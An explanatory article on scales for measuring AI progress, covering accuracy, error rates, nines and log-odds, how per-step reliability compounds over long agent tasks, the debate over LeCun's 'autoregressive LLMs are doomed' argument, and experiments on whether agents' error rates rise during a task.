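# Error rates, nines of reliability and accuracy as scales for AI progress

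## Why does a rise from 90 to 99 percent accuracy look small?

Researchers usually track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing the scores of successive systems on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks, such as photographs to label or recordings to transcribe, with right answers or an agreed way of grading. A system's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right.

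Whether a rise from 90 to 99 percent accuracy looks small depends partly on how people compare the two numbers. Subtracting one from the other gives a gain of nine percentage points, a short step near the top of a chart that runs from 0 to 100. Comparing error rates makes the change look much larger, because the system makes one tenth as many mistakes as before.

### Accuracy, error rate, nines and odds

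Accuracy is the share of attempts that succeed, and the error rate is the share that fail. If every attempt either succeeds or fails, the error rate is one minus accuracy. The two don't add up to one when a system declines to answer some questions. If it gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 5 wrong and declines the other 15, its accuracy is 80 percent and its error rate is 5 percent, not 20.

Another way to write down the same information is to count nines. An accuracy of 90 percent is one nine, 99 percent is two and 99.9 percent is three. The general rule, as Cook (2019), in *Nines and sigmas*, gives it, is that n nines means a failure probability of 10 to the power of minus n. Turned around, that makes the number of nines equal to minus the base-10 logarithm of the error rate:

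nines = −log₁₀(error rate)

The logarithm fills in the values between whole nines. At 95 percent accuracy the error rate is 0.05, which comes to about 1.3 nines. Dividing the error rate by ten always adds exactly one nine, and halving it always adds about 0.3, wherever the system started. (So 99.5 percent is 2.3 nines. It looks as if it ought to be two and a half.)

In *Nines of safety* (2021), the mathematician Terence Tao proposed nines as a general unit for the chance of avoiding a bad outcome. He noted that if attempts are independent and each has n nines, the first failure comes on average at attempt 10^n. That is the tenth attempt with one nine and the hundredth with two, a difference that matters a lot for tasks with many steps.

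Odds are successes divided by failures, so a system with 90 percent accuracy has odds of 9 to 1. Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With base-10 logarithms, an accuracy of 99.99 percent has log-odds of about 4. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) points out that this figure roughly matches the number of nines. The match follows from the definitions, because log-odds equal the number of nines plus the logarithm of the accuracy, which is almost zero when accuracy is almost 100 percent.

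| Accuracy | Failures per 10,000 attempts | Nines | Odds of success | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.30 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1.00 | 9 to 1 | 0.95 |
| 95% | 500 | 1.30 | 19 to 1 | 1.28 |
| 99% | 100 | 2.00 | 99 to 1 | 2.00 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 3.00 | 999 to 1 | 3.00 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 4.00 | 9,999 to 1 | 4.00 |

Going from 90 to 99 percent accuracy adds nine percentage points, cuts failures tenfold and raises the odds of success elevenfold, from 9 to 99. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent adds only 0.9 points, yet it cuts failures tenfold again and raises the odds about tenfold. A step that adds more points can even cut failures by a smaller factor. The rise from 90 to 95 percent adds five points and halves failures, while the rise from 95 to 99 percent adds four points and divides failures by five. In a reply to a reader of his post, Tao compared two one-point differences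 in success rate. He noted that 98 and 99 percent are 0.3 nines apart, while 50 and 51 percent are only 0.01 nines apart.

### Why accuracy flattens near 100 percent

Gains in accuracy shrink because of arithmetic, as would gains in any quantity that cannot pass 100 percent. The number of percentage points an improvement adds equals the old error rate multiplied by the share of errors it removes. Removing nine tenths of the errors adds 9 points for a system that fails 10 percent of the time, 0.9 points for one that fails 1 percent of the time, and 0.09 points for one that fails once in a thousand attempts.

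Suppose a system starts with an error rate of 40 percent and its developers halve that rate every year. Accuracy rises from 60 percent to 80, 90, 95 and then 97.5 percent, with yearly gains of 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 points. The accuracy curve flattens, even though the developers remove half the remaining errors each year.

Suppose the error rate starts at 40 percent and falls by a factor of two in the first year, three in the second, four in the third and five in the fourth. It drops to 20 percent, then 6.7, 1.7 and 0.3. Accuracy rises by 20, 13.3, 5 and 1.3 points, so its curve flattens even though the error rate falls by a larger factor each year. An accuracy curve can therefore flatten near the top whether that factor is shrinking, constant or growing, and the curve alone is a poor way to tell which.

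The error rate barely moves when accuracy is near zero. A system that improves from 1 to 10 percent accuracy also gains nine points, but its failures per 10,000 attempts drop only from 9,900 to 9,000, a cut of about 9 percent. In nines, it goes from 0.004 to 0.046, and both values round to zero at the nearest tenth, the precision Tao recommends. Its successes, however, rise from 100 to 1,000. This is an enormous change for somebody who needs a few successes and can throw the failures away, but a chart in nines would not show it.

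Odds treat the top and bottom of the accuracy scale alike. A rise from 1 to 10 percent takes the odds of success from 1:99 to 1:9, an elevenfold increase, and a rise from 90 to 99 percent also multiplies them by eleven. In log-odds, the first rise runs from −2.00 to −0.95 and the second from 0.95 to 2.00. They mirror each other because the log-odds of failing are the log-odds of succeeding with the sign reversed, which a later version of Zamalloa-Chion's post, *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, gives as a handy rule.

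### Where the habit of counting errors comes from

Nines came to AI from engineering, particularly from people who run computer services. They measure availability, the share of time that a service is up, and usually translate it into downtime, which makes the step from 99 to 99.9 percent look larger. Google's *Availability Table* lists 36.5 days of downtime a year for a service with 90 percent availability, 3.65 days at 99 percent, 8.76 hours at 99.9 percent, 52.6 minutes at 99.99 percent and 5.26 minutes at 99.999 percent.

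Patterson, writing in the USENIX magazine *;login:*, credits marketing departments with the shorthand of giving only the number of leading 9s. In his example, a system runs for 55,555 hours on average before it fails and then takes a day to repair. It is up about 99.96 percent of the time, which marketers would call "3 nines" (the logarithm gives 3.4). He reports that well-run servers reached two or three nines. Kevin Kelly's *The March of Nines*, in The Technium, describes chip makers counting the purity of silicon crystals in the same way. Kelly observes that each further nine seems to add "only a tiny amount" when the opposite is true.

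Availability is a share of time and accuracy is a share of attempts, so applying nines to accuracy is a close but inexact borrowing. For services that are partly up, or whose load varies through the day, Google recommends counting the percentage of operations that failed, which is the same kind of quantity as an AI system's error rate. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who used to work on self-driving cars, has applied nines in this way, saying "that's just the first nine" of a demo that works 90 percent of the time, as quoted by VentureBeat.

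Researchers in speech recognition had their own version of this habit by the 1990s. They published error rates, and the natural way to compare two error rates is relative error reduction, the share of the old system's errors that the new one eliminates. Their standard measure is the word error rate. NIST's *ASR Metrics*, from the US standards institute that ran many of the tests, defines it as the number of words that the system inserted, dropped or replaced, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. (Because inserted words count, a bad enough transcript can score above 100 percent, so this error rate is not quite one minus accuracy.)

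*1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports a lowest word error rate of 13.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent the year before, a drop of 2.7 points, or a sixth of the errors. A slide that credits NIST's 1999 report, *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark*, marks its error axis at 100, 10 and 1 percent, the usual marks of a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances mean equal relative cuts. Speech researchers were still reporting errors in 2016, when *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) announced that Microsoft's system had caught up with professional transcribers on recorded phone conversations between strangers, with an error rate of 5.8 percent against their 5.9.

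Image recognition followed the same pattern. In its best-known benchmark, the yearly ImageNet challenge, systems had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the right category was not among the system's five best guesses. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.94 percent, down from the previous winner's 6.66 percent, and called this a "26% relative improvement". Measured as accuracy, the same change is a rise of 1.72 percentage points.

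Elsewhere in the same paper, they test a component on a smaller network. The share of photographs for which the network's first guess is wrong falls from 33.82 to 32.64 percent, which they call "a 1.2% gain". This gain is in percentage points, while the 26 percent is relative. Comparing the two figures directly would make the 26 percent improvement look more than twenty times as large as the other. It is about seven times as large in relative terms and about one and a half times as large in points. Readers therefore need to know which kind each percentage is before comparing them.

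*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the winning scores of the ImageNet challenge, which show how much the two ways of counting diverge over several years. The last three columns follow from the error rates.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Points gained since the row above | Share of errors removed | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | a system without deep learning | 28.2% | – | – | 0.55 |
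| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 11.8 | 42% | 0.79 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 9.7 | 59% | 1.17 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% | 1.45 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 1.3 | 37% | 1.65 |

The gain in points shrinks to a ninth of its first value, while the share of errors removed varies between 37 and 59 percent. The last row covers two years and the row above it only one, yet the two-year step removed a smaller share of errors. Progress therefore slowed by this measure too, but far less than in the column of points.

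### The dispute over flattening scores

People often take a benchmark curve that levels off as a sign of diminishing returns, while critics attribute the levelling to the scale. Constantin has held both views. In *Performance trends in AI* (2017), she saw rapid gains in ImageNet accuracy from 2012 and then a levelling-off, and suggested that deep learning might be nearing its limits there. After others objected, she withdrew the claim, writing less than a month later in *More on progress in image recognition* (2017) that accuracy was bound to "flatten out" because it cannot exceed 100 percent. When she plotted minus the logarithm of the error rate, which is the number of nines up to a constant factor, progress on ImageNet looked roughly like a straight line. A commenter on *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* similarly objects to judging ImageNet by percentages once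 scores have passed 90, and adds that some of the remaining errors must be mistakes in the official labels.

Trying several scales can show whether a conclusion depends on the choice of scale. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses three to test whether AlexNet's win in 2012 was a sudden break with the earlier trend. They are the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse (the average number of images per mistake), and AlexNet does not amount to more than ten years of progress at once on any of them. The test is not very demanding, because only two earlier years of competition set the trend, but the result is the same on all three scales.

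The critics' argument also does not explain every flat curve. Constantin's first post included MNIST, an old benchmark of handwritten digits. The best error rate on it was 0.7 to 0.8 percent in 1998, about 0.4 percent five years later, and 0.21 percent roughly fifteen years after that. Accuracy gained a similar number of nines in each period, a little under 0.3, but the second period lasted three times as long. When Constantin redrew her charts on the logarithmic scale, she named only MNIST as a possible exception to the upward trend.

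## How does reliability per step compound over a long task?

Much of the work that people now give to AI involves a series of dependent steps. An AI agent, usually a large language model (LLM) connected to tools, works through a task one action at a time, for example by running a command, reading the output and then editing a file. An error in one action can ruin everything after it, whereas a mistake on one ImageNet photograph has no effect on the next. Some tasks take hundreds of actions, so an error rate that looks tiny for a single step can determine whether the agent finishes.

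### The simplest model

Suppose a task has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, its step accuracy. The chance of getting the first two steps right is p × p, the chance for the first three is p × p × p, and the chance of completing all n is

success = pⁿ

An agent with a step accuracy of 99 percent completes two steps 98 percent of the time and ten steps 90 percent of the time. At 69 steps, its chance of completing all of them drops just below one half. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also uses this 69-step example.

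The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of error, whatever happened before it. It also assumes that any error makes the whole task fail, so the agent never repairs a mistake and no mistake is harmless.

If some steps are harder than others but errors stay independent, the accuracies still multiply, and one unreliable step can lower the success rate more than all the others combined. An agent that is 99.9 percent accurate on 99 steps and 50 percent accurate on one more completes the task 45 percent of the time. Perfecting the 99 easy steps would raise that only to 50 percent.

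Either assumption can fail. Wang and colleagues treat pⁿ as only a baseline, because an agent can recover from an error and still succeed, and dependence between steps can push the true success rate well above or below pⁿ. A survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), the formula predicts that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 will complete about 35 percent of the 20-part workflows, but the model completed 72.7 percent, perhaps partly because of how the test grades long workflows. The formula is still worth working through because both sides of a well-known dispute about language models start from it.

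When errors are rare, there is a quick way to estimate pⁿ. Write ε for the error rate of a step, so that p = 1 − ε. An agent that carried on regardless would make nε mistakes on average over n steps, and its chance of making none is close to e^(−nε). (It is never higher than that, as a short proof in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows.) So the number to look at is the average number of mistakes per task. For a task of 100 steps:

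| Step accuracy | Nines per step | Average mistakes in 100 steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 2 | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 4 | 0.01 | 99% |

When attempts at a task average one mistake each, 37 percent of them still contain no mistakes, because others contain two or more.

The error rate in each row is a tenth of that in the row above, but the success rate rises by 37 points, then 54, then 9. A fifth nine would add 0.9 points. The success rate on a task of fixed length levels off as it nears 100 percent, just as accuracy on a single question does.

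A longer task shifts the steep part of the curve. Suppose an agent's step accuracy starts at 50 percent and gains one nine at a time, rising to 95, 99.5, 99.95 and 99.995 percent. Its success rate on the 100-step task rises from practically zero to 0.6, 61, 95 and 99.5 percent. Someone watching only this score would see a long failure, a sudden breakthrough and then a plateau, even if the agent gained nines at regular intervals.

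### How long a task can the agent complete?

The length of the task has no such ceiling. Instead of fixing the length and measuring success, one can fix the success rate and ask how many steps the agent can manage. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this number the horizon length. It follows from the formula in two lines. If H is the length at which the success rate equals s, then

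p^H = s, and therefore H = ln(s) / ln(p)

This is the paper's Proposition 1, except that the paper rounds up to a whole step. When p is close to 1, ln(p) is close to −ε, where ε is the error rate, so the horizon length is roughly −ln(s)/ε. For a success rate of 50 percent, −ln(s) is about 0.69, so an agent that errs once in a thousand steps has a horizon of about 690 steps.

| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success | Horizon at 99% success |
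|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 steps | 2.1 steps | 0.1 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |

Each additional nine multiplies the horizon by about ten at any required success rate. (A horizon of 0.1 steps means that the agent cannot complete even one step at the required rate.) Raising the required success rate from 50 to 99 percent divides the horizon by 69, however accurate the agent is. To succeed 99 percent of the time on tasks that it now completes half the time, the agent needs about 1.8 more nines per step.

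Horizon length and nines are therefore nearly the same measure. When the error rate is small, the base-10 logarithm of the horizon at 50 percent success equals the number of nines minus about 0.16. A chart of horizon length on a logarithmic axis therefore has nearly the same shape as a chart of nines, while on a linear axis the same progress curves steeply upward.

A one-point gain in step accuracy also lengthens the 50 percent horizon far more when accuracy is already high. Going from 90 to 91 percent adds less than one step, while going from 98 to 99 percent adds about 35. In their appendix, Sinha and colleagues show that the horizon grows with step accuracy at a rate of roughly 0.69 divided by the square of the error rate. When the error rate halves, a small gain of the same size therefore adds four times as many steps.

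They also point to sharp growth in horizon length once step accuracy passes 80 percent, but the formula has no threshold there. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon whether the agent starts at 80 percent accuracy or 99.8 percent. Where the curve on their chart seems to turn upward depends on the range of the axes.

### One formula, two conclusions

The best-known use of pⁿ is a pessimistic argument by Yann LeCun, then at Meta. He presented it in March 2023 at a New York University debate, *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (NYU, 2023), on a slide headed "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the ones before it.

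LeCun (2024) showed the slide again in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*. He defines e as the probability that any given token takes the model outside the set of correct answers. Many different wordings can be correct, so an unusual word does not by itself count as an error. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)."

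How quickly accuracy falls depends on e, the chance of an error at each token. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a fully correct answer halves about every 70 tokens if e is 1 percent, and about every 700 if e is 0.1 percent. For an answer of 10,000 tokens to be right half the time, e would have to be about 1 in 14,000. Miranda accepts the algebra but disputes the assumptions that errors are equally likely everywhere, independent and impossible to repair. LeCun has conceded part of this, calling the independence of errors "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he still repeated the "doomed" claim in September 2025.

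An online debate in 2023, *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, shows that much of the disagreement is about tone. One of LeCun's defenders grants that halving the error rate would be an outstanding feat, but complains that it "merely doubles" the length of text that a model can keep coherent. An opponent rejects the assumption that errors are fatal, replying that a model can notice an error partway through an answer and correct it.

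Sinha and colleagues keep both assumptions for the sake of argument, and treat the same doubling as good news. They ask what step accuracy an agent would need for its horizon at 50 percent success to double every period. If the horizon is one step at the start, it must be 2^t steps after t periods. Putting that into the formula for H gives

p = 2^(−1/2^t)

They chose doubling because METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had found that the length of software task leading models completed half the time was doubling about every seven months. METR measures length in human working time, so treating it as a number of steps is a further assumption. The values below follow from the formula.

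| Period | Horizon at 50% success | Step accuracy needed | Points gained | Nines | Nines gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 50.0% | – | 0.30 | – |
| 1 | 2 steps | 70.7% | 20.7 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 4 steps | 84.1% | 13.4 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 8 steps | 91.7% | 7.6 | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 16 steps | 95.8% | 4.1 | 1.37 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 32 steps | 97.9% | 2.1 | 1.67 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 64 steps | 98.9% | 1.1 | 1.97 | 0.30 |
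| 7 | 128 steps | 99.5% | 0.5 | 2.27 | 0.30 |

The same trend slows down, holds steady or speeds up depending on the column. By the last rows, each gain in accuracy is half the one before, while the gain in nines has settled at 0.30 per period. The horizon grows by more steps every period.

If the error rate per step stays constant, the chance of success approaches zero as a task gets longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that no model it tested reached perfect step accuracy on any non-trivial task, and concludes that every one of them must miss any fixed reliability target on a long enough task. That is correct if the error rate stays constant, but it would also be correct of a person who made one uncorrected mistake in a million steps, so it reveals little about language models in particular.

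The optimists can instead start with a fixed task. For any length and any success rate below 100 percent, some step accuracy below 100 percent is enough. This is consistent with the pessimists' statement, and the two sides disagree only about how low the error rate, e, can go. If it stayed at 1 percent forever, the 50 percent horizon would never pass 69 steps. In posts collected on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* (roughly, "autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes"), LeCun allows that training can make e smaller but denies that it can remove the problem entirely. But his conclusion follows only if e stays too high for the tasks people care about, and the formula provides no evidence about that.

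The optimistic argument depends on developers removing about half of the remaining errors in every period. Sinha and colleagues show which step accuracies would keep the horizon doubling, and their abstract describes the gains involved as marginal, but they are marginal only in percentage points. If the error rate fell more slowly, from 10 percent to 5, 3.3 and 2.5, accuracy would still show shrinking gains, from 90 percent to 95, 96.7 and 97.5. The horizon, however, would grow by only about seven steps each time, from 6.6 to 13.5, 20.4 and 27.4.

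### What counts as a step?

LeCun treats each token as a step, while someone studying agents might count a command, a web page visited or a finished part of the job. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* states its version of the formula for "a chosen decomposition into N steps". The choice of decomposition changes the numbers a great deal.

Suppose an analyst merges every k steps into one larger step. The larger step succeeds only if all k small ones do, so its accuracy is p^k. Its error rate is 1 − (1 − ε)^k, which is about kε when kε is small. Multiplying the error rate by k removes log₁₀(k) nines, so merging steps in groups of ten removes about one nine, and in groups of a hundred about two.

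Take two imaginary coding agents. Agent A makes a fatal error once in 100,000 tokens and agent B once in a million. Their nines depend heavily on the unit:

| What counts as one step | Agent A | Agent B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 5.00 nines | 6.00 nines | 1.00 |
| One file of 500 tokens | 2.30 nines | 3.30 nines | 1.00 |
| One project of 20 files | 1.02 nines | 2.00 nines | 0.98 |
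| Ten projects in a row | 0.20 nines | 1.02 nines | 0.82 |

Agent A has five nines or one, depending on what counts as a step, so a statement such as "this agent has three nines per step" means little without a definition of the step. The difference between the agents is much less sensitive to that definition. It stays at one nine until the steps become so large that agent A usually fails them, and then it shrinks. The ratio of their horizon lengths doesn't change at all, because merging k steps divides both horizons by exactly k, so B's horizon is ten times as long as A's in every row. Comparisons between systems, or between this year's system and last year's, can therefore remain valid even when a change of unit makes the separate figures meaningless.

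This holds only when the analyst relabels the steps without changing how the agent does the work. Actually splitting the work up differently can change how well the agent does it. Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of steps fixed, varied how many a model had to handle per exchange, and found no single best number. Qwen3 32B did worse with many small exchanges, while Gemma3 12B did best with very small or very large ones.

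Comparing different kinds of task is harder still. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) notes that agents controlling a body can fail within a few actions, while web agents can handle a similar number well. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single count defines a long task. They describe an agent in a simulated company that took 98 actions over 22 minutes, most of them spent waiting for a reply that never came. The two actions that mattered were renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, because only those changed anything outside the agent.

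The same paper separates the steps a task requires from the steps an agent takes. Repeated failures can turn a task of twenty steps into a run of eighty. If a researcher then sets n to eighty, it includes steps caused by the agent's errors and overstates the length of the task. Measuring length by the time a skilled person needs avoids this problem, because that time does not depend on how often the agent fails.

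## Do real agents fail at a constant rate?

The formula pⁿ holds only if an agent is as likely to make a mistake on step 500 as on step 5. Some researchers test this by giving a model a long, monotonous task and scoring every step, and they have mostly found that the error rate rises as the task goes on. Others compare an agent's success on tasks of different lengths. Early results from this method suggested a constant error rate, and later ones suggested a rate that falls during a task, which seems to directly contradict the step-by-step tests.

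### Scoring every step

Sinha and colleagues wanted a simple task that a model could fail only through mistakes in execution. They put a dictionary in each model's prompt that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model was given a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so it needed no outside knowledge or plan.

Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training), answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of having made no mistakes. With a constant step accuracy of 99 percent, a model would take 69 turns to fall to that level. Falling to 50 percent in 15 turns implies an average step accuracy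 of about 95.5 percent, so accuracy must have been lower on later turns than on the first.

A wrong total carries over into every later turn, so counting each wrong total as a new mistake would exaggerate the decline. The researchers therefore also scored each turn separately, checking only whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, right or wrong. This accuracy also fell over time.

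There were two likely causes. The text the model had to track was getting longer, and it contained more of the model's own mistakes. A language model learns to continue text in keeping with what came before, so a transcript full of errors might lead to further errors. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was still lower than on turn 1, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy dropped further as they added more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

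Larger models did better over many turns. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but planting errors in it still made them less accurate.

Thinking models, which write out reasoning before they answer, resisted the effect. The thinking versions of Qwen3 were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after one with no errors. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. For models that don't think first, deleting earlier turns helped, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

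In a final experiment, the researchers measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models could do no more than six. Thinking models did far better, though their results varied greatly. The last two columns below convert their results into error rates, assuming a constant rate.

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy | Implied errors per step | Nines per step |
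|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 | 4.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 | 3.3 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 | 2.7 |

These models are from 2025. Their implied error rates are rough, because a model can add numbers in any order or in groups, so 2,176 additions need not be 2,176 dependent steps. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this and describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

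### Later tests

*The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) had models follow the rules of a finite-state machine, which is a set of states with instructions for moving between them. Accuracy per turn also fell over time, mainly in smaller Qwen models.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) examined which part of a task goes wrong. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed 400 ledger records one at a time. It had to count the records, copy a code, add two numbers, and flag any code it had seen before. Over 20 runs, the error rate for flagging repeats rose from about 0.2 percent per step in the first half to 1.1 percent in the second. The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps, and the error rate for copying and adding stayed between 0.37 and 0.49 percent, with no clear trend.

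Even the first of those rates rose partly because later steps were harder. The extra mistakes came from codes the model had last seen 150 or 300 steps before, which could only turn up late in the run, and from new codes that it wrongly flagged as repeats. Late in the run, it had many more old codes to confuse the new ones with. The model did not get worse at recognising codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier. An error rate can therefore rise during a task without the model getting any worse at a given kind of step.

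Serval also planted an error, adding 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier answers. In all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count came before each message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. A persistent error like this is enough to ruin a task if the final answer depends on it. This is a different problem from self-conditioning, in which old errors make new ones more likely.

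Removing old text does not always help. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* found that limiting how much context an agent could see made its success fall more steeply with each doubling of the number of steps, while padding the context left the slope about the same. This seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' finding that deleting earlier turns helped. A likely reason is that the running total in their task depends only on the latest value, whereas an agent making a series of decisions may need information from much earlier.

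The newest models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event sets off the next. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored lower as the number of stages grew, but the size of the drop depended on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra's score dropped least when it ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. Without that tool, its score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences.

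However, a constant error rate could also produce a drop of that size. Losing 15 percent of the score at each of ten further steps would leave about a fifth of it. A constant rate could also explain the result in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), in which average accuracy differed by about 43 percent between procedures of 5 and 95 steps. Success falls with length under any error rate above zero, so showing that the rate itself rises requires scoring each step or running an experiment like the one with planted errors.

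Long chains of steps do not always fail. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model work through MD5, a standard formula for computing a file's checksum, in 196 dependent tool calls, and presents the result as evidence against pessimism about compounding errors. At a constant 99 percent accuracy per step, the chance of getting through all 196 steps is only 14 percent. However, the researchers used repeated answers to make the arithmetic reliable.

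### Chains of school maths problems

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, tested the formula more directly. They linked problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions, so that the answer to one supplied a number in the next. Their main model, the small Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, solved 82.79 percent of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 68.54 percent of chains of two and 56.75 percent of chains of three, but it solved 35.06 and 20.07 percent.

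They attribute the shortfall to skills that a single problem does not require, such as keeping track of intermediate results. To teach those skills, they trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only when the final answer was right. Training began with single problems and moved on in stages to chains of five. For comparison, they used the same amount of computing to train on single problems alone.

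| Problems in the chain | pⁿ prediction before training | Solved before training | After training on single problems | After training on chains of up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 82.8% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 68.5% | 35.1% | 37.1% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 56.7% | 20.1% | 21.4% | 36.4% |
| 4 | 47.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 38.9% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 9.8% |

Both kinds of training raised accuracy on single problems by three or four points. Training on single problems barely helped with chains, while training on chains raised success on chains of two by 23 points and nearly tripled it on chains of four and five. These gains depended on training in stages; training only on chains of five, or on a random mixture of lengths from the start, did not produce them. In this experiment, accuracy on short tasks was a poor guide to accuracy on long ones, and contrary to the optimistic reading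 of pⁿ, small gains per step did not automatically add up to long horizons.

The trained model still fell short of the formula, which predicts 74 percent for chains of two at its new accuracy of 86 percent.

It is less clear that the error rate kept rising along the chain. Dividing each success rate by the one above it gives a rough accuracy for each added problem. Before training, this was 42 percent for the second problem, 57 for the third, 33 for the fourth and 53 for the fifth. Most of the damage came with the first link, and after that the figures jump about with no obvious trend. Linking may also make the problems themselves harder, because it replaces the original numbers with calculated ones. (In the paper's own example, somebody writes a letter whose number of pages is the answer to a question about saving for a wallet.)

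### Success against task length

Real work rarely divides into steps that somebody can score. METR therefore scores whole tasks and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time the tasks take humans. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's 50 percent time horizon.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for these curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents have a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far, and Ord measured the stretches in minutes of human working time. This is pⁿ again, with minutes in place of steps. If T is the 50 percent time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

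success = 2^(−t/T)

Radioactive atoms decay by the same formula, so Ord called T the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work therefore has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work.

As with steps, the formula lets the 50 percent horizon determine every other horizon. The 80 percent horizon should be 0.32 times as long. METR had estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He reported that the formula fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) later compared the same two kinds of curve on a set of maths and programming puzzles,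 and both curves ranked the models in much the same way.

The people in METR's data did not fit the constant-hazard formula. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so the formula would give them a success rate of about 0.4 percent on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20 percent.

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical statisticians use when the risk of failure changes over time. It adds one number to Ord's formula, the shape κ:

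success = 2^(−(t/T)^κ)

When κ is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. When κ is above 1, the hazard rises over time, as it does for a machine part that wears out, and when κ is below 1, it falls. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model he tested, with leading models between about 0.6 and 0.9, and a κ of about 0.37 for people. Each time the time spent on a task doubles, the hazard drops by about 24 percent if κ is 0.6 and about 35 percent if κ is 0.37. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but their κ values were not noticeably different.

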